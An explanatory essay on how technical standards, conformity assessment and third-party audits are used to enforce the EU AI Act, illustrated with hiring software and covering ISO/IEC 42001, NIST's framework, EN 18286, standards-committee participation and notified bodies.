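# Technical standards and third-party audits as means of making AI developers comply

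## What do standards and audits add to a law on AI?

Governments use technical standards and third-party audits to try to make AI developers comply with the law. A technical standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out requirements or methods against which others can check a product or an organisation. A third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by an organisation independent of the developer and its customers. Both are much older than AI. Toy and lift makers have long followed standards, and listed companies pay outside accountants to audit their accounts. Using standards to fill in the details of legislation became settled policy in the European Union in 1985, when, according to the European Ombudsman, lawmakers began to limit product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies.

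Laws on AI have adopted this arrangement for practical reasons. A parliament can require an AI system to be traceable, accurate, or open to human oversight, but an engineer cannot build a system from such a general requirement, and an inspector cannot tell from it whether the engineer has done enough. Standards add the missing detail, and auditors provide some of the staff and expertise that public authorities lack.

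### One duty, from the statute to the sanction

When one company builds and sells software that ranks job applicants and an employer uses it, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, calls the company the provider and the employer the deployer. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027, under an amendment described in the law firm Shumaker's note *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

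Article 12 of the Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to record events automatically over its lifetime. These logs are meant to show when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to let the provider follow its product after sale, and to let the employer monitor it in use. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits, the Act also lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the names of the people who verified a match. It has no such list for hiring software, so the provider has to work out whether to log every score, every time a recruiter overrules the ranking, or only the errors.

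A standard narrows the choice of how to comply. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough of a system's behaviour from its logs to verify that it ran as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Either an authority or the provider must be able to do this. The provider sets the level of traceability by asking questions about the hazards it has identified. If a harm is irreversible, for instance, the provider has to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. The draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, which would cover discrimination against a job applicant. The retention period therefore matters a good deal in hiring, since people who miss out on a job because of a faulty ranking may not learn of it for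 months, if ever.

A second draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, is the European edition of a text from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It describes what a single log entry can hold, including a timestamp, an identifier for the component or user behind it, a code for the type of event (an error, a prediction, a human override), the data and a mark of severity. The provider must also explain in its technical documentation how it decided which events were relevant. Neither text was final when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) discussed them in June 2026. The catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date of the European edition, about six months before the duty begins. Using such a standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists it, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means it is taken to meet the legal duties the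 standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

The provider then builds the logging. When the software scores an application, it records the time, the model version, the features it read and the score. It adds another entry when a recruiter moves the applicant up the list. The employer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. Whether such entries are enough is disputed. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from how people handle a system, through muddled roles or oversight that nobody really exercises, and that logs of inputs, outputs and timestamps miss them. For example, a log can show that a recruiter accepted the ranking, but usually not whether the recruiter read the applications first.

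An auditor compares the evidence with the standard. For the hiring system, an auditor might draw fifty applications from the employer's files, look for each one in the logs, check that the model version in the logs matches the one in the documentation, and ask the provider why it left out some type of event. The AI Act lets providers of hiring software do their own conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a system meets the Act's requirements. They use an independent auditor if they want one, if a customer makes it a condition of purchase, or if another law requires it.

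Someone has to vouch for outside auditors, and accreditation bodies do this by examining whether an auditing or certifying firm is competent for a particular kind of work. According to the American National Standards Institute, these bodies are themselves held to an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and may be reviewed by their peers. No higher body checks the accreditors unless a government oversees them.

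The last link is a public authority with the power to punish. Every EU country has market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale. They can demand the provider's documentation and logs, order it to correct or withdraw the system, and back the order with fines. The 2026 amendment moved the dates but left conformity assessment, market surveillance and sanctions in place (DLA Piper, 2026). Without this link, the others are much less effective. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it critical that auditors have meaningful standards to audit against and that companies have strong incentives to comply with them.

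Standards and audits can only enforce the duties that lawmakers put in the law. Software that marks down older applicants, and records each instance with an accurate timestamp, satisfies a duty to keep logs. An auditor working strictly from the logging standard would have nothing to report. Much of the logs' value is that they would help someone else prove the discrimination. But the Act covers data quality and accuracy under separate duties, and each of those needs its own standard, evidence and check.

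### Who checks, and what the words mean

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, found that people who write about AI use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) interchangeably, so different people expect different things from the same exercise. Standards bodies are stricter about terminology and use "conformity assessment" as the umbrella term. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines it in *Conformity Assessment Basics* as the demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements.

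The first distinction is who does the checking. In a first-party check, the supplier examines its own work, as when staff at the hiring software company sample their own logs. A second-party check is done by someone with a stake in the deal, usually the buyer. For example, the employer's IT department might inspect the product before signing. A third party is independent of both and has no interest in their transaction. NIST treats government as a fourth category because of its regulatory role, whereas the ISO definition that CEN reproduces in the international logging draft counts government agencies as third parties. Under that ISO definition, an audit done on behalf of the organisation is still first-party, so a developer that hires a consultant to run its internal review has not obtained an independent audit.

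A company's own assessors can look at everything, while outsiders often see only the public product. Bogen says self-assessment is thorough and leaves a paper trail for later scrutiny. Outsiders, however, can ask whatever they like and publish what they find. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", but they also think published information is too limited to replace the companies' own assessments. They propose letting independent auditors see confidential material under controlled conditions.

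The second distinction is between an evaluation and an audit. An evaluation tests what an AI model can or does do. To evaluate the hiring software, a tester might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. An audit is a systematic, documented comparison of evidence with criteria. The auditor of the hiring company may run the CV test or read the results of someone else's, and will also want to know whether the company acted on them. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, for any measurement or analysis of a system or the organisation that runs it, and reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true.

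Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, process or person meets specified requirements. Accreditation is a formal statement that an organization is competent to test, inspect or certify. According to ANSI, the source of both definitions, a manufacturer may test its own product and declare that it conforms, but may not certify it. So a "certified" badge on the hiring software ought to mean that an outside body has confirmed that the software meets specified requirements. A buyer deciding how much to trust the badge would then ask who accredited that body, and for what.

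### Three kinds of rule

What an auditor can check depends on the type of rule the law sets. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work that they regulate. Technology-based rules apply when the firm acts, and prescribe a device or a step. Performance-based rules apply to the output, and set a result that the firm must reach or avoid but let it choose how. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage, and require the firm to analyse its own risks and write internal rules for dealing with them. For hiring software, the three types might look like this.

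| Kind of rule | Possible rule for hiring software | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Record the time, model version and score for every application | Firms work alike, and their technology changes slowly |
| Performance-based | Keep the gap in selection rates between men and women below a set limit | Government can measure the result at an acceptable cost |
| Management-based | Work out how the system could harm applicants, choose controls, record them and review them | Firms differ, and results are hard to measure |

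Food safety shows how the third kind works. American meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that does little against microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The processor charts every stage of production and lists what could go wrong at each. It picks the points where it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each, and decides how and how often to check the limit and what staff will do when a reading exceeds it. It keeps records throughout. The processor chooses the limits itself and needs no prior approval, but inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

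Such rules vary in how much they require of firms. After a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators began work on rules that now require firms with dangerous chemicals to analyse each process, write operating procedures and arrange a compliance audit every three years. A Massachusetts law requires firms that use toxic chemicals to draw up a plan for using less of them and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but Coglianese and Lazer note that firms do not have to carry out the plan.

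AI closely fits the conditions for management rules. Developers know far more than regulators about how their systems work, and much of what they know is confidential. Their products vary and change fast, and Brundage and colleagues say an audit finding about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks. Good measures of the result are also scarce. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement on what the key risks are or how they might arise. A regulator in that position can hardly prescribe the right technique or set a numerical standard for safety, but it can require the developer to have a process.

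The first European standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, deals with management. It sets out how a provider in any sector should define, run and maintain a quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for getting the product right. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced the standard in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October 2026 as a harmonised standard, which is one written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. When the standard was approved, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* told consumers to expect "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". An auditor can use the standard to confirm that the procedures exist and that people follow them, but not that they will deliver this protection.

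Even the logging duty shifts in this direction. In the statute, it reads like a technology-based rule requiring providers to install logging. Under the draft standards, the provider identifies hazards, chooses a level of traceability, selects events to log according to risk, records its reasons and keeps reassessing the selection. The reason, according to the introduction to the international text, is that nobody can fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

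Management rules are appealing because they leave planning to firms, which have the knowledge to do it well, but firms may lack the motive. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans unless the regulator can make them take the public goal seriously in their plans and then act on them. They also note that it is unclear what counts as good management. The regulator cannot simply measure the outcome to find out whether a firm is managing well, because regulators choose this kind of rule when the outcome is hard to measure. It can still inspect the plan, the records and the conduct of the staff, which is why laws of this type often bring in auditors.

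Coglianese and Lazer hold that where government can measure the outcome, a performance rule will generally cost less than a prescribed technology. Such a rule also leaves firms free to choose their methods. The choice of rule for AI therefore depends on the risk, because some risks are easier to observe than others. An employer can count the applicants its software rejects, and a legislature that agreed on a measure of unfair rejection could set a limit on it. But nobody can count the attacks that a general-purpose model might help someone carry out, and for that sort of risk it is much harder to replace a rule about the developer's process with a performance rule.

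## Who writes AI standards, and what do they require?

Most of the AI standards auditors can use today cover a developer's processes. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. In the United States, many companies use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for the same purpose, and the European Union has asked for a separate set of standards to support the AI Act. The bodies that write these documents differ a good deal in who may take part and vote.

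### The committees

The international bodies ISO and IEC share a committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually called SC 42. According to ISO, it dates from 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts and vote. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet.

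CEN and its sister organisation for electrical technology, CENELEC, are also made up of national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and in May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Five working groups draft the standards. The committee has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

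Much of JTC 21's early output came from SC 42. Most of the 11 documents JTC 21 had published by June 2025 were adopted ISO/IEC texts, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The European Commission prefers international standards, as long as they fit the law. A choice made in SC 42, where the EU itself has no vote, can therefore end up in a European standard.

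NIST works differently because it is a government agency. Congress told it to write a risk framework for AI, and its staff held workshops, published drafts for comment and decided the final text themselves, without a vote of national delegations. The first version came out in January 2023 and is free to download.

### From proposal to vote

An international standard starts as a proposal, and the national members vote on whether to take it up. A working group of experts, who speak for themselves and not for their countries, then writes a draft. The national members comment on the draft, the group works through the comments, and the draft advances once there is consensus. ISO takes consensus to mean that no important interest continues to oppose the draft on a substantive issue, so unanimity is not required.

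The draft logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, followed this process. ISO registered it as a Draft International Standard on 17 September 2025, and ETUC reported that a three-month ballot would follow in November, after time for translation. A draft passes at this stage if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Experts who want changes have to persuade their national body to ask for them.

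Standards that JTC 21 writes itself go through a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national standards body. The working group deals with the comments, and the members of CEN and CENELEC then vote formally, although since October 2025 JTC 21 may skip that vote if the enquiry goes well. The European Commission has no vote at any stage. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers and did no drafting. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the Commission had later decided to assess each standard it had requested before it went to public enquiry.

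### What the two main texts require

An organisation that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 first decides which of its activities and AI systems the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks, choose controls, keep records and carry out internal audits, and management reviews the results and corrects any problems. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, suppliers and information for users. The organisation may leave out a control if it explains why.

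Clause 6.1.4 requires the organisation to have a process for assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, both in its intended use and through foreseeable misuse. The organisation must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment. It must also repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals and when it plans significant changes.

The company selling hiring software could meet this requirement with a written procedure, a dated assessment of how the ranking might affect older applicants or people with career gaps, and minutes recording what management did about the findings. An auditor might pick a recent update from the release history and ask for its assessment. If the company retrained its model in March but last assessed it the previous summer, the auditor would probably record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement.

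NIST's framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting in which a system will operate and the people it may affect, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers how the organisation responds to the risks it finds. Each function breaks down into outcomes. One under "manage" is that the organisation has a way to override or switch off a system that no longer performs as intended, and has made particular people responsible for doing so.

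As evidence, the hiring software company could show a shutdown procedure that specifies who may withdraw the product and what measurement should prompt them to do so, along with a record of a drill or a real case. If an update made the software reject almost everyone with a foreign degree, the record should show when staff noticed, who moved customers back to the previous version and how long that took.

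The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. A company can adopt the parts it finds useful. An auditor can still use it as criteria, but must first agree with the client on which outcomes to check and what would count as achieving them.

### What a certificate leaves open

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that an organisation's management system meets the standard. The standard sets no limits on error rates, on gaps between groups of applicants, or on what a general-purpose model may help its users do. Two developers can both be certified even if one tolerates ten times as many errors as the other, provided that each has assessed the risk, recorded its reasons and followed its own plan. A frontier developer could be certified without any outside body testing its model.

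People who have worked on the European standards see the same weakness. In *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, JTC 21's chair Sebastian Hallensleben said that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, gave the example of a company that takes every prescribed step to detect and correct bias in data, and so complies with the law, while "the harm may still be there".

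SC 42 is also working on testing standards, including one on red-teaming. A standard method would make results easier to compare, but someone still has to decide which results are good enough. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, goes somewhat further by requiring regular technical tests of the product.

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's duty on quality management, mainly because ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sits on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit. This criticism is slightly unfair, since the standard's impact assessment does cover harm to people outside the organisation, but the organisation decides how much weight to give the findings. JTC 21 wrote a separate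 standard, EN 18286, after a dispute that, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, delayed the work by more than a year.

### Who takes part

There is no official public list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who said they were involved. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four at Microsoft.

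In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still in the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that a questionnaire inside JTC 21 had since found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

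It is hard to say which count is more accurate. Corporate Europe Observatory relied on what people said about themselves online and missed many of them, since the Commission knew of more than 200 experts at the time. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission gave the Ombudsman no response rate and did not explain who counted as independent, which matters because a self-employed consultant may have a technology company as a client.

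Neither count measures influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there really follow the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert described a meeting where seven people from seven countries agreed with one another and all turned out to have the same line manager. Both spoke anonymously. Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert when both worked for the same company.

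Companies join standards work through the national standards bodies. A small German firm can join the German body, while a multinational can join in every country where it has a branch. The national bodies also hold the votes, and industry has a strong presence on the committees whose membership is public. Companies supplied 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch AI committee, and only two of the 89 members of the British one came from civil society.

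The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems. The Commission's reasoning is a good argument against excluding such people, but a weaker one against making them disclose whom they work for.

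### The cost of a seat

Participants pay membership fees to a national body and usually cover their own travel, but the time required is a bigger burden. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that gathering her members' views and attending the meetings was a full-time job, and someone at another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Newcomers also face colleagues who have written standards for twenty years. In a presentation to EU governments, JTC 21 listed inexperience among its difficulties and reported that many of its experts were new to drafting (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025).

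The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, to support their standards work in all fields. The grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the workers' organisation ETUC. The four organisations have no vote, but some have influence. The small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in all five working groups. The Commission says that EU funding mostly offsets the organisations' costs, but acknowledges that the length of the process and a lack of skills still hold them back.

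These groups find it harder to follow the work at the international level. ISO lists ETUC, Consumers International and the small-business organisation as liaison bodies of SC 42, so they can contribute but not vote. But when the committee met in Sydney in October 2025, none of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend in person, so they had to report on the meeting from its documents.

### Closed meetings and paid texts

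In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. But CEN and CENELEC's internal rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal without consent who else was in a meeting or whom those people work for.

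CEN and CENELEC replied that anyone can comment during the public enquiry and that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The Commission added that it did not hold the information, that publishing working papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and that anyone who wanted to see the papers could apply to join a national body.

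The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and had subjected their work to meaningful review. She still encouraged it to press them for more openness and made several suggestions. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations.

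Readers usually have to pay for finished standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, went to court after the European Commission refused them copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toys. The EU Court of Justice ruled in their favour on 5 March 2024 (case C-588/21 P). It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is therefore an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

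The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal lists it, and that the judgment therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or participants' names. In a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not taken a position on minutes and lists of participants. The judgment does not oblige ISO to provide free access to ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission has not accepted as a harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC now acknowledge that their sales policy is subject to the judgment. Sales help pay for standards work, so the standards bodies would have to replace that income if access were free.

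### Can a committee decide what risk is acceptable?

A more basic objection is that some of these decisions do not belong in a standards committee at all, even one with better representation and public minutes. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made an early version of this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), where they expected much of the real rule-making to happen in private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. When the European Ombudsman opened her inquiry, her office likewise said that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

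For some duties in the AI Act, lawmakers have largely made the political choices already, and the committee only works out the details. But Article 9 requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable" without setting a level. Engineers can work out how to measure the gap in selection rates between men and women, and how large a sample they need, but they are not trained to decide how wide a gap society should tolerate.

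Another answer is that elected and public bodies keep control. The Commission checks each standard before listing it, and the European Parliament or any member state can object afterwards. These checks can stop a standard that falls short of the law, but they are less useful where the law sets no threshold to compare the standard with. The Commission also says it may not interfere with technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements.

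Committees often avoid deciding how much protection people get by prescribing a process, as the logging drafts do. This keeps the decision away from the committee's engineers but leaves it to the company that sells the product. The Commission's checklist for standards, however, asks for wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and a more precise standard requires the committee to decide more itself.

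The solution is for lawmakers to set more of the thresholds themselves. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls for product laws with enough substance to leave standards bodies little discretion, and says these bodies should not define ethical values or fundamental rights. The EESC, an EU advisory body, likewise insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. Giorgi objects to private organisations deciding on fundamental rights but sees some advantage in leaving technical details to them, since a law that included every detail would be even more complex. For instance, a law could cap the gap in selection rates, and a standard could specify the statistical test.

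The same division of labour is harder to arrange for catastrophic risk from AI, although there is a precedent in nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. A public authority chose the number, and engineers estimate whether a plant meets it. There is no agreed method for making such an estimate for an AI model, so if a legislature chose a number, auditors could not check whether a model met it. JTC 21 has not had to address this problem, because the European Commission's request covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, and a voluntary code of practice deals with general-purpose models. For now, frontier developers largely decide for themselves how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

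## How does EU law tie standards to legal compliance?

Article 40 of the AI Act gives providers that follow a listed harmonised standard a presumption of conformity. The European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must then show that the system does not conform.

Suppose an authority suspects that software for marking exams is inaccurate. If the provider followed a listed standard on accuracy, the authority needs evidence, such as its own test results, that the software still fails the Act's accuracy requirement. If the provider devised its own test, the provider must persuade the authority that the test was good enough. The legal requirement is the same in both cases, and software that fails it is unlawful.

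The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. A provider that follows a logging standard, for example, is not presumed to meet the accuracy requirements. A harmonised standard has an annex that shows which articles its clauses support. The presumption also does not protect a provider from claims by injured customers. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) points out that a provider can complete the whole procedure and still be liable for a defective product.

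Article 41 provides a fallback if standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission may write "common specifications" if the bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce a standard that does not meet the request or does too little to address fundamental rights. It may do so only if no listed standard covers the requirement and none is likely to within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard but are harder to depart from, since a provider that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. They would also move drafting from private committees to a public body. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late arrival of both standards and common specifications as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

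### Which systems need an outside assessor?

It is easy to assume that an independent auditor examines every high-risk AI system before it goes on sale. For most of the uses that the Act lists, the provider does the assessment alone. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the rules, although its paragraph on regulated products predates the Omnibus. With the new text, they work like this:

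| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied listed standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
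| AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under an EU law. Providers in the first row cannot choose one under the Act, because Article 43 requires them to use the procedure called internal control. They can still hire an auditor privately, but the audit has no special legal status.

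According to the Act's recitals, this choice is suitable for an initial phase because professional certifiers have limited experience with risks of this kind. The Commission may later extend the notified-body procedure to the other listed uses without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

Under the rule for biometrics, a company that sells face-recognition software needs a notified body if no standard exists, if it has applied only part of one, or if it has ignored a common specification. If the Commission lists a standard with a restriction, the company needs a notified body for the restricted part. Each new standard therefore brings providers closer to assessing themselves, and a complete set would let all of them avoid outside assessment. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration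 or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk if it is either the product itself or a safety component, and the law governing the product requires a third-party assessment. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip that assessment if it applies harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues noted that a literal reading of the Act would then exclude the AI in such products from the high-risk category, but argued against that reading because it would make part of Article 43 pointless. The Omnibus supports their position, since its recitals treat the AI in these products as high-risk. The manufacturer can still assess itself, but only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. A toy maker that met every toy standard would therefore still need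 an outside assessor if no such AI standards or specifications existed.

Custom-made medical devices are a clearer gap. EU medical device law exempts most of them from third-party assessment, even in classes where a failure could kill the patient. Because the AI Act takes its classification from that law, its high-risk rules do not cover AI used as a safety component in the exempt devices. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design. They want the Act to account for the risk from the AI itself, since the people who wrote the product laws mostly did not have AI in mind.

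This part of the system no longer covers machinery. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

### What a notified body does

Under the Act's own procedure for notified bodies, in Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and may test the AI system. After approving the management system, the body keeps it under surveillance and can run more tests. Under internal control, the provider checks its own management system once, before sale, and nobody is assigned to check later whether it still works.

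Jacobs and colleagues consider continuing surveillance essential because a system that learns in use may become less accurate or more biased, and because an assessor can only tell over time whether a company follows its own procedures. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which would have more work if the law required more outside assessment, but their argument is sound. It applies to hiring software as much as to face recognition. Providers that use internal control must monitor their products after sale, but a market surveillance authority reviews the results only if it decides to ask for them.

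The same paper found a second weakness, in the rules for regulated products. The original Act required the assessor to examine the AI system's documentation but not always the provider's management system. Under the Commission's Omnibus proposal, an assessor could in some cases have approved the management system without examining the AI. The final text requires both examinations, along with surveillance, so lawmakers seem to have fixed this weakness.

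To become a notified body, a firm applies to a national authority and must show that it is competent, independent and impartial. Accreditation is the preferred proof. For Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, because the job involves more than auditing a management system. A new list of codes for biometric systems, regulated products and types of AI technology limits each body to work it is qualified to do.

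Bodies already designated under the product laws may assess AI in the products those laws cover if the authorities have checked the bodies' independence, expertise and certain other points. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus lets them apply for both designations in a single application, where the product law provides for one.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the European Commission's AI Office now has sole supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and of those integrated into very large online platforms, with some exceptions. If such a system needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment.

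### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286:2026 is the standard for Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission listed it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, reproduced in part on CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) catalogue page, defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes what customers expect. Under the draft's definition, software that recruiters love could still be of poor quality if it doesn't meet regulatory requirements.

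The draft starts with a compliance strategy. The provider decides which AI systems the management system covers and works out which legal requirements apply to them. It must choose a method for meeting each of the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The method may come from a listed standard, a common specification, another standard or the provider's own engineers. Management must adopt a quality policy, assign responsibilities and provide competent staff.

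Later clauses cover the product's life cycle: design, testing, data management, documentation, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and the correction of failures. An annex gives guidance on consulting people whose fundamental rights the system may affect.

In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith writes that the European standard may not let providers pick from a list of controls, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 does. The European standard is therefore stricter about which procedures a company needs, but neither standard sets a limit on a product's errors.

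There is also some doubt about whether the standard would give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Article 40 ties the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which are about the AI system. Article 17 is in Section 3, among the provider's duties. The European Commission's amended request to the standards bodies likewise ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. Smith wrote only that the standard would "hopefully" give a presumption for Article 17. The Omnibus, however, directs the Commission to request standards that support a presumption of conformity with both sections.

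The doubt will probably matter little in practice, because an authority would find it awkward to fault procedures that follow a standard the Commission had reviewed and listed. But under either reading, a provider that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its AI system is accurate, secure or fair.

JTC 21 is drafting standards separate from EN 18286 on risk management (prEN 18228), datasets (prEN 18284), bias (prEN 18283), cybersecurity (prEN 18282) and conformity assessment (prEN 18285). All were still unpublished when EN 18286 came out, and CEN-CENELEC described EN 18286 then as one of the first building blocks. The draft of EN 18286 took its definitions of risk, harm and severity from prEN 18228, which was still a working draft. The Act's requirements apply whether or not a standard exists, so until the Commission lists these standards, a provider has to justify its own methods on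 each subject, with less certainty that an authority will accept them.

### From risk file to declaration

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must first determine whether the software is high-risk. The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use but exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as a tool that only converts CVs into a common format. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasons and register the tool. The ranking software does not qualify because it profiles people, and the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk.

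The company then opens a risk file, where it records what could go wrong and the software's intended purpose, such as ranking applications for office jobs so that a recruiter can decide whom to interview. The software may have learned from past decisions to mark down people with career gaps, many of them mothers. Recruiters may read only the top ten applications. An employer may use the scores to choose whom to promote, which is not the intended purpose but is easy to foresee.

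For each hazard, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Under the draft of EN 18286, the severity of harm to fundamental rights depends partly on how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. For example, an applicant rejected by hiring software can apply elsewhere, but may be rejected everywhere if many employers use the same software.

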